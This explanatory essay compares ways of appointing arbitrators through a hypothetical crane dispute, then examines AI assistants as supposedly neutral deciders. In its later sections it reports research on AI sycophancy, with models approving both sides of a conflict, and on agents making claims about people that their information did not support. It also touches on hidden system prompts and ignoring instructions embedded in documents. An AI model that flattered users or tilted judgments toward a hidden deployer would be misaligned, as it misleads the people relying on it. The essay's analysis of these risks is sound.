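Most records are very short. Of the 449 arbitrators in Rao's data, 236 had only one appointment. Even five decisions are weak evidence of an arbitrator's leanings. An arbitrator who is equally likely to vote for either side will still favour investors in at least four cases out of five about 19% of the time. Among 20 such arbitrators, about four would seem reliably pro-investor through luck alone. Rao's most frequently appointed arbitrators mostly moved towards the average as they cast more votes, as we would expect if their early records were partly luck.

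### Asking an AI model until it agrees

Halvorsen would have plenty of data if it were choosing an AI model. It could give the whole crane dispute to a language model, a program that writes answers to questions, and read the decision a minute later. If it didn't like the answer, it could ask again, change the wording or try a different company's model. It couldn't ask Lindqvist to decide the dispute five times in private and then appoint her only if it liked the results.

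Asking again can work because these models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose each try has a 30% chance of favouring Halvorsen and the tries are independent. The chance that all five go against it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Halvorsen therefore has about an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable answer, which it can show to the tribunal while deleting the others.

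The tries won't be fully independent. Different models have learned from much of the same text, so if Halvorsen has a bad argument, they may all reject it for the same reason. We can represent this simply by supposing that every try gives the same answer in half of all disputes, and that the tries are independent in the other half.

| Number of tries | Independent | Half the disputes get one shared answer | All tries give the same answer |
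|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% | 30% |

With this much correlation, five tries still nearly double Halvorsen's chance of a favourable answer, but that chance can never rise above 65%, however many times Halvorsen asks. The 30% figure is only an illustration. A model might give the same answer every time to an easy question about a missed deadline, but give different answers about who has to prove what broke a crane. Shopping for answers is therefore most useful in close cases, where a tribunal is also most likely to want a second opinion.

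### What a selected answer is worth

An answer that Halvorsen picked from several is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model sides with Halvorsen 70% of the time if Halvorsen has the stronger case and 30% of the time if it has the weaker one. If Tan starts out undecided and Halvorsen asked only once, an answer in its favor should make her 70% confident that Halvorsen has the stronger case.

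If Halvorsen asked five times and would have shown her any favourable answer, she should be only about 55% confident that the case is strong. Assuming the tries are independent, a strong case would almost always produce at least one favourable answer, but a weak case would still do so 83% of the time. The page she is reading may be the same however many times Halvorsen asked, so she needs to know how many other answers there were.

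Costa Verde can do the same. If each try has a 70% chance of favouring it, five independent tries will almost certainly produce at least one favourable opinion. Tan would then have two confident opinions from apparently neutral AI models, one for each side, and would have learned very little from either.

Party appointment is more open than this, because Costa Verde knows that Halvorsen chose Lindqvist and can respond to the choice. Costa Verde cannot see the answers Halvorsen deleted, and no argument it makes can change the one Halvorsen saved.

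### Choosing the model instead of the answer

The companies might try to avoid this by agreeing that one model will answer a question once, in front of both of them. Neither company could then benefit from a lucky answer in a private test. If every model had the same 30% chance of favouring Halvorsen on every try, Halvorsen would learn nothing useful about the official answer from private testing.

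But models may also differ in lasting ways. Suppose four models each side with Halvorsen in 20% of tries and a fifth does so in 70%, so the average is still 30%. Halvorsen can test each model 20 times, notice the difference and propose the fifth as a neutral choice. It then has a 70% chance of winning the official answer, and everything Costa Verde sees will look fair. This is the same strategy as appointing a well-matched arbitrator, except that Halvorsen has 20 decisions from each model on its own dispute, while more than half of the arbitrators in Rao's data had only one appointment to judge them by.

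The wording of the question can give a similar advantage. A model might respond differently to "Did the seller deliver defective cranes?" and "Has the buyer proved that the cranes were defective?", because the second assumes that the buyer has to prove it. Halvorsen could test both privately and suggest the one that works better for it, without hiding any facts or instructing the model to take its side.

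Tan can catch some of this by running the test herself. If Halvorsen gives her one favourable answer and she asks the same model the same question 100 times, she may find that only 30 of the answers favour Halvorsen. But repetition won't reveal a carefully chosen model or question, because the favourable answer will keep coming back. She would also have to try other models, and wording that Costa Verde had helped to write.

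## What could replace appointment by each side, and would it be more neutral?

Studying arbitrators' records helps Halvorsen only because it can use what it learns to choose an arbitrator without Costa Verde's agreement. If an institution appointed all three arbitrators, that research would be much less useful, and Dahl, Rojas and Tan would all depend on the same body for their appointments.

The Netherlands has chosen this method for investment disputes. In May 2018 it published a draft of its model investment treaty, the template it uses when negotiating with other states. Global Arbitration News reported that the draft dropped party appointment. The final text of 2019 kept the change and leaves every appointment to an appointing authority. The template is not binding until another state signs a treaty based on it, so the change does not affect cases under older Dutch treaties.

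### The institution's own interests

The people who make appointments at an institution probably don't care who broke the cranes, but the institution needs cases, and some customers bring far more than others. If a shipping group files thirty cases a year and Costa Verde files one in a decade, the institution has a commercial reason to avoid arbitrators whom the shipping group dislikes. Staff could do this without being corrupt, simply by remembering which appointments had led to complaints.

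In investment cases, the worry is that governments could influence whoever makes the appointments. The obvious candidates, the World Bank's arbitration centre (ICSID) and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, both have states as members.

When an institution picks the arbitrators, a mild lean can do more harm than a strong one in a party appointee, because it may affect all three seats. Suppose each arbitrator the institution picks finds for its regular customer in 60% of evenly balanced cases. If they vote independently, the customer will win about 65% of those cases. With two party appointees who lean equally strongly in opposite directions, the customer would have an even chance, provided the presiding arbitrator was neutral.

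### Lists that both sides strike and rank

An institution can give up some of its power by offering the parties a list of candidates. The economists de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight analyse a common version in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014). The institution sends both sides an odd number of names, say five. Each side strikes two and ranks the other three without seeing the other's answers. The institution then appoints the candidate with the best combined ranking among those neither side struck, and draws lots if there is a tie.

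If the two companies care only about which way an arbitrator leans, they will rank the candidates in opposite order. Halvorsen will strike the two candidates friendliest to buyers, Costa Verde will strike the two friendliest to sellers, and the one in the middle will be appointed. Lindqvist would probably be struck. But if four of the five candidates share her view on proof, the appointed arbitrator will share it too.

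Parties also care about fees, speed and expertise, so their rankings often overlap, which gives them a reason to misreport. Suppose Halvorsen ranks five candidates in the order Adeyemi, Brandt, Cohen, Duarte, Evans. Costa Verde agrees, except that it puts Brandt ahead of Adeyemi. If both are honest, each strikes Duarte and Evans, and Adeyemi and Brandt tie. Halvorsen can do better by striking Brandt instead of Duarte, because Adeyemi then wins outright. Costa Verde can strike Adeyemi for the same reason. If both try this, they end up with Cohen, whom both like less than Adeyemi or Brandt.

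De Clippel and colleagues judge a procedure for selecting an arbitrator by two tests. It should never select someone when both sides would have preferred another arbitrator, and it should never give a side someone from the bottom half of its ranking. They prove that if the parties act strategically, no procedure in which they choose simultaneously can guarantee that both tests are met.

Their alternative is shortlisting, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other appoints one of those three. If Halvorsen went first, it would list Adeyemi, Duarte and Evans, and Costa Verde would appoint Adeyemi. Going first is an advantage in this example, but a coin toss can decide who does.

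The researchers compared the two procedures in an experiment with 158 students at New York University, who chose among five options worth between nothing and $1. In the table, a result is poor if it failed either test.

| The two students' preferences | Honest answers under strike-and-rank | Poor results, strike-and-rank | Poor results, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
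| Opposed only on the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on first choice, same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed throughout | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did significantly better in every row except the third. In that row, when a partner left the obvious compromise off the shortlist, some students punished them by choosing an option that was worse for both. Lawyers might be less willing to do that at a client's expense.

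Real parties may misreport their preferences too. Data from New Jersey public employment disputes between 1985 and 1996 include 249 occasions on which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two separate cases, although neither had served in the meantime. The employer reversed the order in about a third of them. The reversals could be strategic, but an employer might also prefer one arbitrator for a pay dispute and the other for a dismissal.

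Both of the economists' tests measure whether the parties like the arbitrator, not whether the arbitrator is impartial. Someone who always awards half the claim could easily pass both. In Klement and Neeman's model, giving each side a veto can even lead a fair arbitrator to balance her record.

### Hiding who made the choice

Under strike-and-rank, neither company gets an arbitrator of its own. Blind appointment lets each company keep its choice but hides from the arbitrators who made it. The CPR Institute, whose commission had condemned partisan arbitrators, calls its version screened selection. Under CPR's *2013 Administered Arbitration Rules* (2013), it works as follows:

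1. CPR sends both companies a list of candidates from its own panels, with their availability and any possible conflicts of interest.
2. Within ten days, each company names three candidates in order of preference and tells CPR and the other company.
3. In the same ten days, either company may object that a candidate lacks independence or impartiality, and CPR rules on the objection.
4. CPR appoints each company's first choice, or its next choice if an objection succeeds.
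5. Meanwhile, CPR appoints the chair from a separate list that both companies rank.

Nobody may tell the arbitrators which company chose whom, and neither company may talk to them privately about the case. Halvorsen therefore cannot interview Lindqvist, and she will not know which company appointed her.

There is little evidence on how often parties use the procedure. André and Rosenberg (2015), in *Selecting Party-Appointed Arbitrators Through a Screened Selection Process*, write that parties "regularly agree" to it, particularly in financial disputes and high-value contract cases. They give no figures, and André worked for CPR. Rosenberg had co-written Brower's defence of party appointment, so the idea has at least some appeal among defenders of that system. Troutman's *The 2018 Update to the CPR's Non-Administered Arbitration Rules*, a law firm's commentary, treats the 2018 revisions as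 a sign that blind selection was gaining acceptance. But André and Rosenberg list the 2007 edition of the same rules among those that already included it.

Blinding removes much of what Rogers valued in a party appointee, because Rojas can't take special care that her colleagues understand Costa Verde's case if she doesn't know that Costa Verde chose her. This drawback should matter to defenders of party appointment, but André and Rosenberg overlook it. They see "no obvious downside" to blinding because at worst the level of bias will stay the same.

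Blinded arbitrators may also guess which side appointed them. If they guess correctly three times in four and act on each guess as if it were certain, the wrong guesses would offset some of the right ones. Blinding would then halve the 20-point shift in Puig and Strezhnev's survey, to 20 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.25 = 10 points.

Arbitrators with well-known views will find it easiest to guess which side appointed them. When Halvorsen's lawyers quote Lindqvist's article in their first brief, she will have a fair idea of which side appointed her. In *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*, Puig still considers blinding promising compared with the alternatives because the parties keep a role in forming the tribunal, though he accepts that it may correct only some of the bias.

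### Courts with permanent judges

In a standing court, governments rather than the parties to a case choose the judges, and they do so before the case arises. *Appointing Arbitrators* (Grant and Kieff, 2022) describes the European Union as the most active advocate of such courts for investment disputes. Ecuador told UNCITRAL that arbitrators might decide cases with future appointments in mind. Russia and China wanted to keep the parties' right to appoint, which Russia argued builds confidence in the system.

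The EU has written investment courts into recent trade agreements. Its 2016 agreement with Canada provides for a tribunal of five EU nationals, five Canadians and five people from other countries. A joint committee of the EU and Canada appoints them. Three members hear each case, one from each group, and the one from a third country presides. A Canadian mining company that sues under this agreement has no say in who hears its case, but one of the three will be Canadian.

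UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) proposes a court that any state could join. Member states would nominate candidates, a committee would check their qualifications, and the states would elect judges by secret ballot, with seats divided among the regions. Judges would draw a salary and serve a single term, provisionally nine years. The court's presidency would assign each case to a panel at random and replace any judge who shared a nationality with either side, whereas the EU–Canada agreement keeps such judges.

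These reforms are still being negotiated. ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*, from a Russian research centre that follows the talks, dates the wider reform from 2017 and gives 2027 as its planned completion. At its session in June and July 2026, the commission adopted extra arbitration rules for investment cases and finished the statute of a centre to advise poorer countries, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). That centre might help states avoid the poor appointments that Traxler described. The working group still has to agree on the court's statute in the coming year. Delegates discussed the reforms again in Viet Nam in September, according to IOMed (2026), an intergovernmental mediation body. Singapore has offered the court a building, as reported in *Singapore will bid to host international tribunal for investor-state disputes* (Lum, 2026).

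The main objection is that only states would vote for the judges, who would decide claims brought by investors against states. The draft encourages governments to consult business associations before nominating anyone, but gives investors no vote. It would also bind the judges to any interpretation of the law that the member states agreed on.

A single term removes a judge's need to please anyone for reappointment, and a government that votes for a judge can't know which cases that judge will hear. Governments also want different things. A country whose companies own mines abroad may want judges who protect investors, so the court's leaning would depend partly on which states joined. But every member state could one day be a defendant. If that made them all prefer cautious judges, the preference would affect every panel, and there would be no investor's appointee to offset it.

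### Letting software choose

*Don’t rage against the machine*, a 2020 essay in the journal Arbitration International, accepts Paulsson's complaint but rejects his solution because institutions have interests and biases too. It proposes that an AI system select the human arbitrators, with some input from the parties. Arbitrators would then owe their appointments to nobody. The essay predicts that this would reward merit instead of connections, increase diversity, and end arbitrators' incentives to write compromise awards or use dissents to advertise themselves.

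The prediction about dissents is the most convincing, since a dissent can't win an arbitrator another appointment from a party that no longer makes appointments. The prediction about compromise goes too far, because three arbitrators chosen by software would still need a majority, and Tan might still lower her figure to get a second vote.

How well the system promotes merit and diversity depends on who builds it and what they train it on. If they train it on past appointments, it will tend to recommend people who already get most of the work, such as Lindholm's super-arbitrators. They could train it on results instead, but then somebody would have to decide what a good result is. The system would recommend different arbitrators depending on whether that meant speed, few successful challenges or satisfied parties.

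If an institution commissions the software, its staff make these decisions once, for every case, and the parties may never learn what they were. If the parties choose the software in their contract, a company that arbitrates often can test several systems on imaginary disputes beforehand and propose the one that picks arbitrators the company likes.

A lottery among qualified candidates would also mean that arbitrators owe their appointment to nobody, and it needs no training data. Software could still improve the match between arbitrator and dispute, for example by finding people who understand welding, and a lottery could then choose among them.

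### Which method deals with which effect?

In the table, the second column concerns selection and the third concerns affiliation.

| Method | Can a side pick an arbitrator for helpful views? | Does the arbitrator know of one side to thank? | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution appoints everyone | No | No | The institution |
| Strike-and-rank | Only if the other side leaves the name in | No, both sides had a say | Whoever writes the list |
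| Blind appointment | Yes | Only by guessing | Whoever writes the list |
| Standing court | No | No | Governments |
| Software | Perhaps, by testing it first | No | Its designers and whoever hires them |

Blind appointment is the only one of these aimed purely at affiliation, and it does little about selection. That is a serious limit, because affiliation alone probably can't explain van den Berg's one-sided dissents. Striking names acts directly on selection and also weakens affiliation, since an arbitrator whom both companies accepted has no reason to favour either. Institutions and standing courts address both effects between the parties, but a party that distrusts whoever makes the appointments can't offset their choices.

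Parties who want to keep some choice could combine CPR's screened selection with a right to strike names. Screened selection lets a company object to a candidate's conflicts of interest but not simply to her opinions. If each company could first strike a few names without giving a reason, Costa Verde could remove Lindqvist, and the arbitrator Halvorsen chose instead would still not know which company had chosen her.

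## Can an AI assistant supplied by one side be impartial?

Suppose that, as a cheaper alternative to three arbitrators, Halvorsen offers to have the AI assistant on its customer website read both companies' arguments and propose a fair result at no charge. The assistant introduces itself as impartial. But Halvorsen chose it, pays for it and wrote its instructions, so Halvorsen has far more control over the assistant than it ever had over Dahl.

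How much this matters depends on the assistant's job. If Costa Verde privately asks an assistant whether to withhold the last instalment, the assistant is an adviser, like the company's own lawyer. It has to be accurate, but nobody expects it to be neutral. An assistant that Halvorsen supplies and presents to both companies as neutral is more like a party-appointed arbitrator, except that Costa Verde gets no appointment of its own. The companies could also agree on a system that neither of them runs, much as they might agree on a sole arbitrator.

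### What Halvorsen may tell the assistant

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation. Users often can't see this prompt. Model developers publish rules about what it can get the model to do.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Here Halvorsen is the developer and Costa Verde is a user, so Halvorsen's instructions prevail in a conflict unless they break one of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose business. That makes sense for a shop's chatbot, since an annoyed customer can shop elsewhere, but Costa Verde can't take a dispute about Halvorsen's cranes to another seller.

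OpenAI accepts that users may not know about a developer's messages and may have different goals from the developer. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, it promises to be transparent about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it, so Halvorsen could keep its system prompt secret. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers subjects such as teenagers and false premises and mentions no change to the ranking.

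Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets a business limit or adjust what Claude does for users. An airline, for example, may tell it not to discuss the weather. But a business may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should not deceive users in ways that could cause real harm, or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. It should also be willing to tell them what it can't help with, even if it can't say why.

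Under these rules Halvorsen could limit the assistant to questions about cranes, but could not have it invent a missed inspection. Many useful instructions fall between these two. For example, Halvorsen might write, "A buyer who withholds payment must prove that the defect existed on delivery." Lindqvist holds this view, but good lawyers disagree about it. An assistant that presented it as settled law would probably be withholding something Costa Verde needs to know. If the assistant mentioned the disagreement but still applied Lindqvist's view, it is much less clear that Halvorsen would have broken any rule. Halvorsen could write its view into the prompt instead of having to find a professor who shares it.

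Costa Verde's protection also depends on whose staff use the assistant. If its own staff do, they count as users. If Halvorsen's staff ask the questions and forward the answers, Costa Verde is outside the conversation. Claude's constitution distinguishes the people Claude acts for from third parties whose interests it should only take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. That standard is decent for a negotiator but insufficient for a judge, who owes both sides more than honesty.

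Both companies also warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The rules are evidence of what the makers intend, but Costa Verde would still need to test how Halvorsen's assistant behaves.

### Who chooses the documents and tells the story

Halvorsen can influence the result without giving any improper instruction. It might give the assistant welding certificates and maintenance manuals but leave out an email in which its own engineer doubted the steel. The assistant could then reason correctly from a one-sided file. Costa Verde can add its own documents, but not an email it has never seen. OpenAI's rules give no authority to instructions inside quoted documents, so the assistant should ignore an instruction in a manual to side with the seller, but this rule doesn't address the missing email.

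How each company describes the facts also matters. Halvorsen might write that the port skipped four inspections, while Costa Verde might write that both cranes cracked at the welds. Both statements could be true. An assistant given only one of them has a reason to favour the company that wrote it, as a human reader would.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) sells a tool called the Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, which gives one party in a construction dispute a simulated decision based on that party's submissions. Halvorsen could sensibly use it to find weak points in its case, particularly if it also entered Costa Verde's best arguments. If Halvorsen left those out and sent the result to Costa Verde as a neutral opinion, the opinion would be worth very little.

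### When the assistant agrees with whoever is asking

Even with a complete file, a model may favour the person it is talking to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for it, defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. A model can do this by praising the user or being vague about their faults.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people who had encountered sycophantic AI advice about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it than those who had encountered non-sycophantic advice. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Even so, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they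 would use it again.

Contract disputes differ from quarrels between friends, and Costa Verde's legal department may be harder to flatter. But if the effect carries over even partly, a private adviser could talk a company out of a good settlement while earning its trust. If both companies consult an assistant separately, it may tell each that it is right, which would make it harder for them to compromise.

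Sycophancy doesn't necessarily help the company that supplies the assistant. When Costa Verde is typing, a sycophantic assistant may agree with Costa Verde even though Halvorsen pays for it. The model's habit of agreeing with the user would then work against Halvorsen's instructions, but the two can't be relied on to offset each other.

One way to detect sycophancy is to describe the same conflict to an assistant from each side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports such a test on 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers compared several personas, or versions of an assistant with different manners. The most sycophantic persona told each side it was not in the wrong in 998 conflicts, or 63%.

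That figure comes from a persona meant to be sycophantic, so it isn't an estimate of how ordinary assistants behave. It is more useful as a warning that whoever supplies an assistant can also choose its persona. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats approval of both opponents in a conflict as the clearest sign of sycophancy, since it requires inconsistent moral judgments. That seems right for most conflicts, though in some neither person did anything wrong.

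Scores for single replies are harder to interpret. *FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT* for counting warmth as sycophancy and regards the two-sided test as a more direct measure of whether a model's approval depends on who is asking. This is the measure that matters for a decision-maker, because Tan can be kind to both companies without favouring either.

### A swap test with 100 disputes

Before accepting Halvorsen's offer, Costa Verde could ask for a similar test. The companies collect 100 old disputes between sellers and buyers of machinery. For each dispute, they give the assistant the seller's account in one conversation and the buyer's account in another, and ask each time who should win. The results might look like this:

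| | Buyer narrates, assistant backs buyer | Buyer narrates, assistant backs seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller narrates, assistant backs seller** | 30 | 40 |
| **Seller narrates, assistant backs buyer** | 24 | 6 |

The assistant backed the seller in 70 of the 100 disputes when the seller told the story and in 46 when the buyer did. With only 100 disputes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 35 points. The same gap of 24 separates the 30 disputes in which the assistant backed the narrator both times from the six in which it backed the absent side both times. The gap is a better measure of how far the narrator sways the answer than the count of 30 alone, because an assistant that answered by tossing a coin would back the narrator both times in about 25 disputes and the absent side both times in about 25 others.

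The two accounts contained different facts, so this doesn't show that the assistant flatters people. The companies would have to change one thing at a time to separate the causes.

| What changes between the two runs | What stays the same | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which company tells the story | The assistant and its instructions | One-sided facts, sycophancy or both |
| Which company the user claims to work for | One agreed file | Sycophancy |
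| Which company the assistant is told has hired it | One agreed file and a user from neither company | Something like the affiliation effect |
| Whether Halvorsen's instructions are present | One agreed file and a user from neither company | The influence of the instructions |

Each comparison needs many disputes or repeated runs, because a model can also change its answer by chance.

The test that varies who hired the assistant copies the design Puig and Strezhnev used on human arbitrators, except that the same assistant can be in both groups. Unlike Rojas, who can't forget who appointed her, an assistant can start afresh on the same file with only the sentence about who hired it changed.

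The basic swap test would miss the worst kind of bias. If the system prompt told the assistant always to back Halvorsen, it would do so whoever told the story, so its answers would be consistent. The view about proof would also produce consistent answers. In the table, 40 of the 64 consistent answers favoured the seller, which may reflect the merits of those disputes or a bias towards sellers. Running the assistant without Halvorsen's instructions would help show which, although a bias could also come from the model's training.

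A test of one kind of sycophancy may not reveal another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also checked whether personas gave up correct answers when users pushed back, and found that this did not necessarily predict how generously they judged users' work. The companies would also need to test the product Halvorsen offers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* points out that companies often design consumer apps to be warm and supportive, so the same model may behave differently when a developer uses it directly.

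### A model wants no fee, but its maker does

Rojas might hope for another appointment. An assistant does not, but its maker wants more customers, and Halvorsen can take its business to a competitor. If Halvorsen uses the assistant in thousands of disputes and Costa Verde encounters it in only one, a maker that adjusts its model in response to complaints will hear far more from Halvorsen. The model could then come to favor Halvorsen without anyone intending it.

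OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to working for users' benefit instead of revenue or time spent on its site. This commitment addresses the right temptation, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Cheng and colleagues' results show why the temptation exists. If people prefer and return to an assistant that takes their side, a company can gain customers by making its assistant slightly less fair. The commitment also doesn't settle what the assistant owes two users who are opponents.

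### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

A system run by an outside institution avoids several of these problems. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that can be decided on documents alone. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, it now takes commercial disputes of the same kind. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

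1. The claimant pays $2,500 and files the claim. The case goes ahead under these rules only if the other side agrees.
2. The parties submit their arguments and evidence in turn, normally with ten business days for each round.
3. The AI summarises the submissions, and both parties check and comment on the summaries.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality, and either party can object.
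5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite it, and then signs the final version.

If the crane dispute went through this system, neither company would write the instructions, and the AI would have both companies' accounts before drafting anything. Costa Verde could also correct a summary that left out the cracked welds.

The training data could still favour one side. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* adds that human experts then refined the system. If most of those awards made buyers prove defects, the system might learn to do the same, however carefully it treated Halvorsen and Costa Verde. The parties can't replace it with a system trained on different awards.

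The association stresses that a human always decides the case. But under its rules the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", and the arbitrator begins with a finished draft. An arbitrator on a short deadline may keep parts of a plausible draft that they wouldn't have written themselves. The parties can't tell whether this has happened, because they never see the draft or the AI's analysis of the main issues. Publishing the draft with the final award would let them compare the two, though it would also give the losing party something to complain about.

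Courts may start to ask whether an AI assistant supplied by one side can be impartial. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how to detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

The system has little track record. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's commentary from May, reports that the system had not produced an award by March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. Quinn Emanuel also mentions critics who doubt that software can judge a witness's credibility. Limiting the system to documents avoids much of that problem for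 now.

The slow start is partly because both sides must agree to use the AI, which is a good safeguard. Once a dispute has begun, a company that suspects the AI will favour its opponent can refuse. An assistant on Halvorsen's website can start giving opinions without that agreement.

### Which arbitration safeguards would work for AI?

The easiest safeguard is disclosure. American practice still allows non-neutral arbitrators if everyone knows they are not neutral, and Halvorsen could similarly have its assistant say that it works for Halvorsen. Costa Verde could then treat the assistant as the other side's representative, check its claims and still use it to exchange documents or offers. Disclosure would not make the assistant fit to decide the dispute, and Costa Verde would not know how far to discount its answers.

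Disclosure can go much further with an assistant than with a person. Halvorsen can disclose the assistant's system prompt, a list of the documents it loaded and the version of the model, but it has no such record of Dahl's sympathies. Costa Verde could then object to the sentence about proof before the assistant read anything. Costa Verde would also need some assurance that Halvorsen was using the prompt it had shown, perhaps by having an outsider run the assistant and keep a record. Even full disclosure of the instructions would leave the effects of the model's training unknown.

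If the companies chose the assistant together, Costa Verde would have a say in the model and the instructions. How much this helps depends on what each company knows, since Halvorsen may have tried several models privately before proposing one. The companies should also agree on a particular version, because an update could make their test results out of date.

If Costa Verde could insist on only one safeguard, it should probably choose a shared file. Each company would see everything the other submitted and could answer it, as in an ordinary arbitration. This directly addresses one-sided narration and makes other problems easier to spot. For example, if both companies have read the same inspection logs, they will notice if the assistant ignores those logs.

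Hiding the parties' identities is easier with software than with arbitrators. Someone can replace the names with "Company A" and "Company B" before the assistant reads the file, and have a user from neither company ask the question. The assistant may still work out which company is which from a Norwegian certificate or a line in its instructions. Hiding names also doesn't remove a bias towards sellers, because the assistant has to know which company sold the cranes.

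The companies could go further and make the swap test part of each decision, running the assistant on each company's account and accepting the answer only if it stayed the same. In the invented example, the assistant would decide 64 disputes and a human arbitrator would decide the other 36. An answer that stays the same can still be wrong, but it wouldn't depend on which company described the dispute.

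### One assistant for each side

The companies could instead copy the tripartite tribunal, with an assistant for each side and a third to decide. Costa Verde would have its own representative, and neither company would have to pretend that its assistant was neutral.

An experiment on a related arrangement suggests some caution. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, acting for people who had to share something scarce. Across 77 scenarios, it compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives the average results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models, where 100% is the best possible outcome for the group.

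| What people had to share | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing work | 64% | 30% |
| Time to get software changes approved before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did.

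The teams failed for several reasons. As the teams grew, fewer agents did anything. In the food and travel tasks, an agent often completed the order before reading a message containing the request. In more than half of these team runs with Anthropic's models, an agent made a claim about someone that its information did not support. The researchers used Claude Opus 5, one of the models they were testing, to identify those claims and did not check its judgments against human ones.

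Nobody in these scenarios had to decide who was right. The people had different wishes but could usually reach a sensible compromise, while Halvorsen and Costa Verde are fighting over $12 million. The scores measured results for the group, and a single agent could do well for the group and still treat one person badly. The results therefore don't show that a shared agent is more impartial, or that Costa Verde should trust one that Halvorsen controls.

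The fixes may be more relevant to a tribunal. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate with Opus 5 from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Adding an agent to lead the team helped with the computing budget. In the food and travel tasks, letting only a lead agent place the order worked no better than trying again, but forcing agents to read their messages first recovered 73% of the runs that had failed with Opus 5. If two opposing assistants present their cases to a third, it is probably not enough to put the third in charge, and it must also read what both sides sent before it rules.

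### Three copies are not three judges

Replacing all three arbitrators with AI models would lose one benefit of having a panel. If three human arbitrators would each get a certain kind of dispute wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same error rate may all make the same mistakes, in which case the panel would be wrong 20% of the time. Using models from different makers would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

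Shared errors would also spread beyond one case. If Dahl misunderstands how cracks form in a weld, his mistake affects only the disputes he sits on, and Tan or Rojas may correct him. A popular model with the same misunderstanding could repeat it in thousands of disputes. The model's error would be easier to find than Dahl's, because anyone with access could ask the model the same question a hundred times. Its maker could then correct the error for everyone. Until someone checked, though, Halvorsen's assistant, Costa Verde's assistant and the one deciding between them could all give the same wrong answer.
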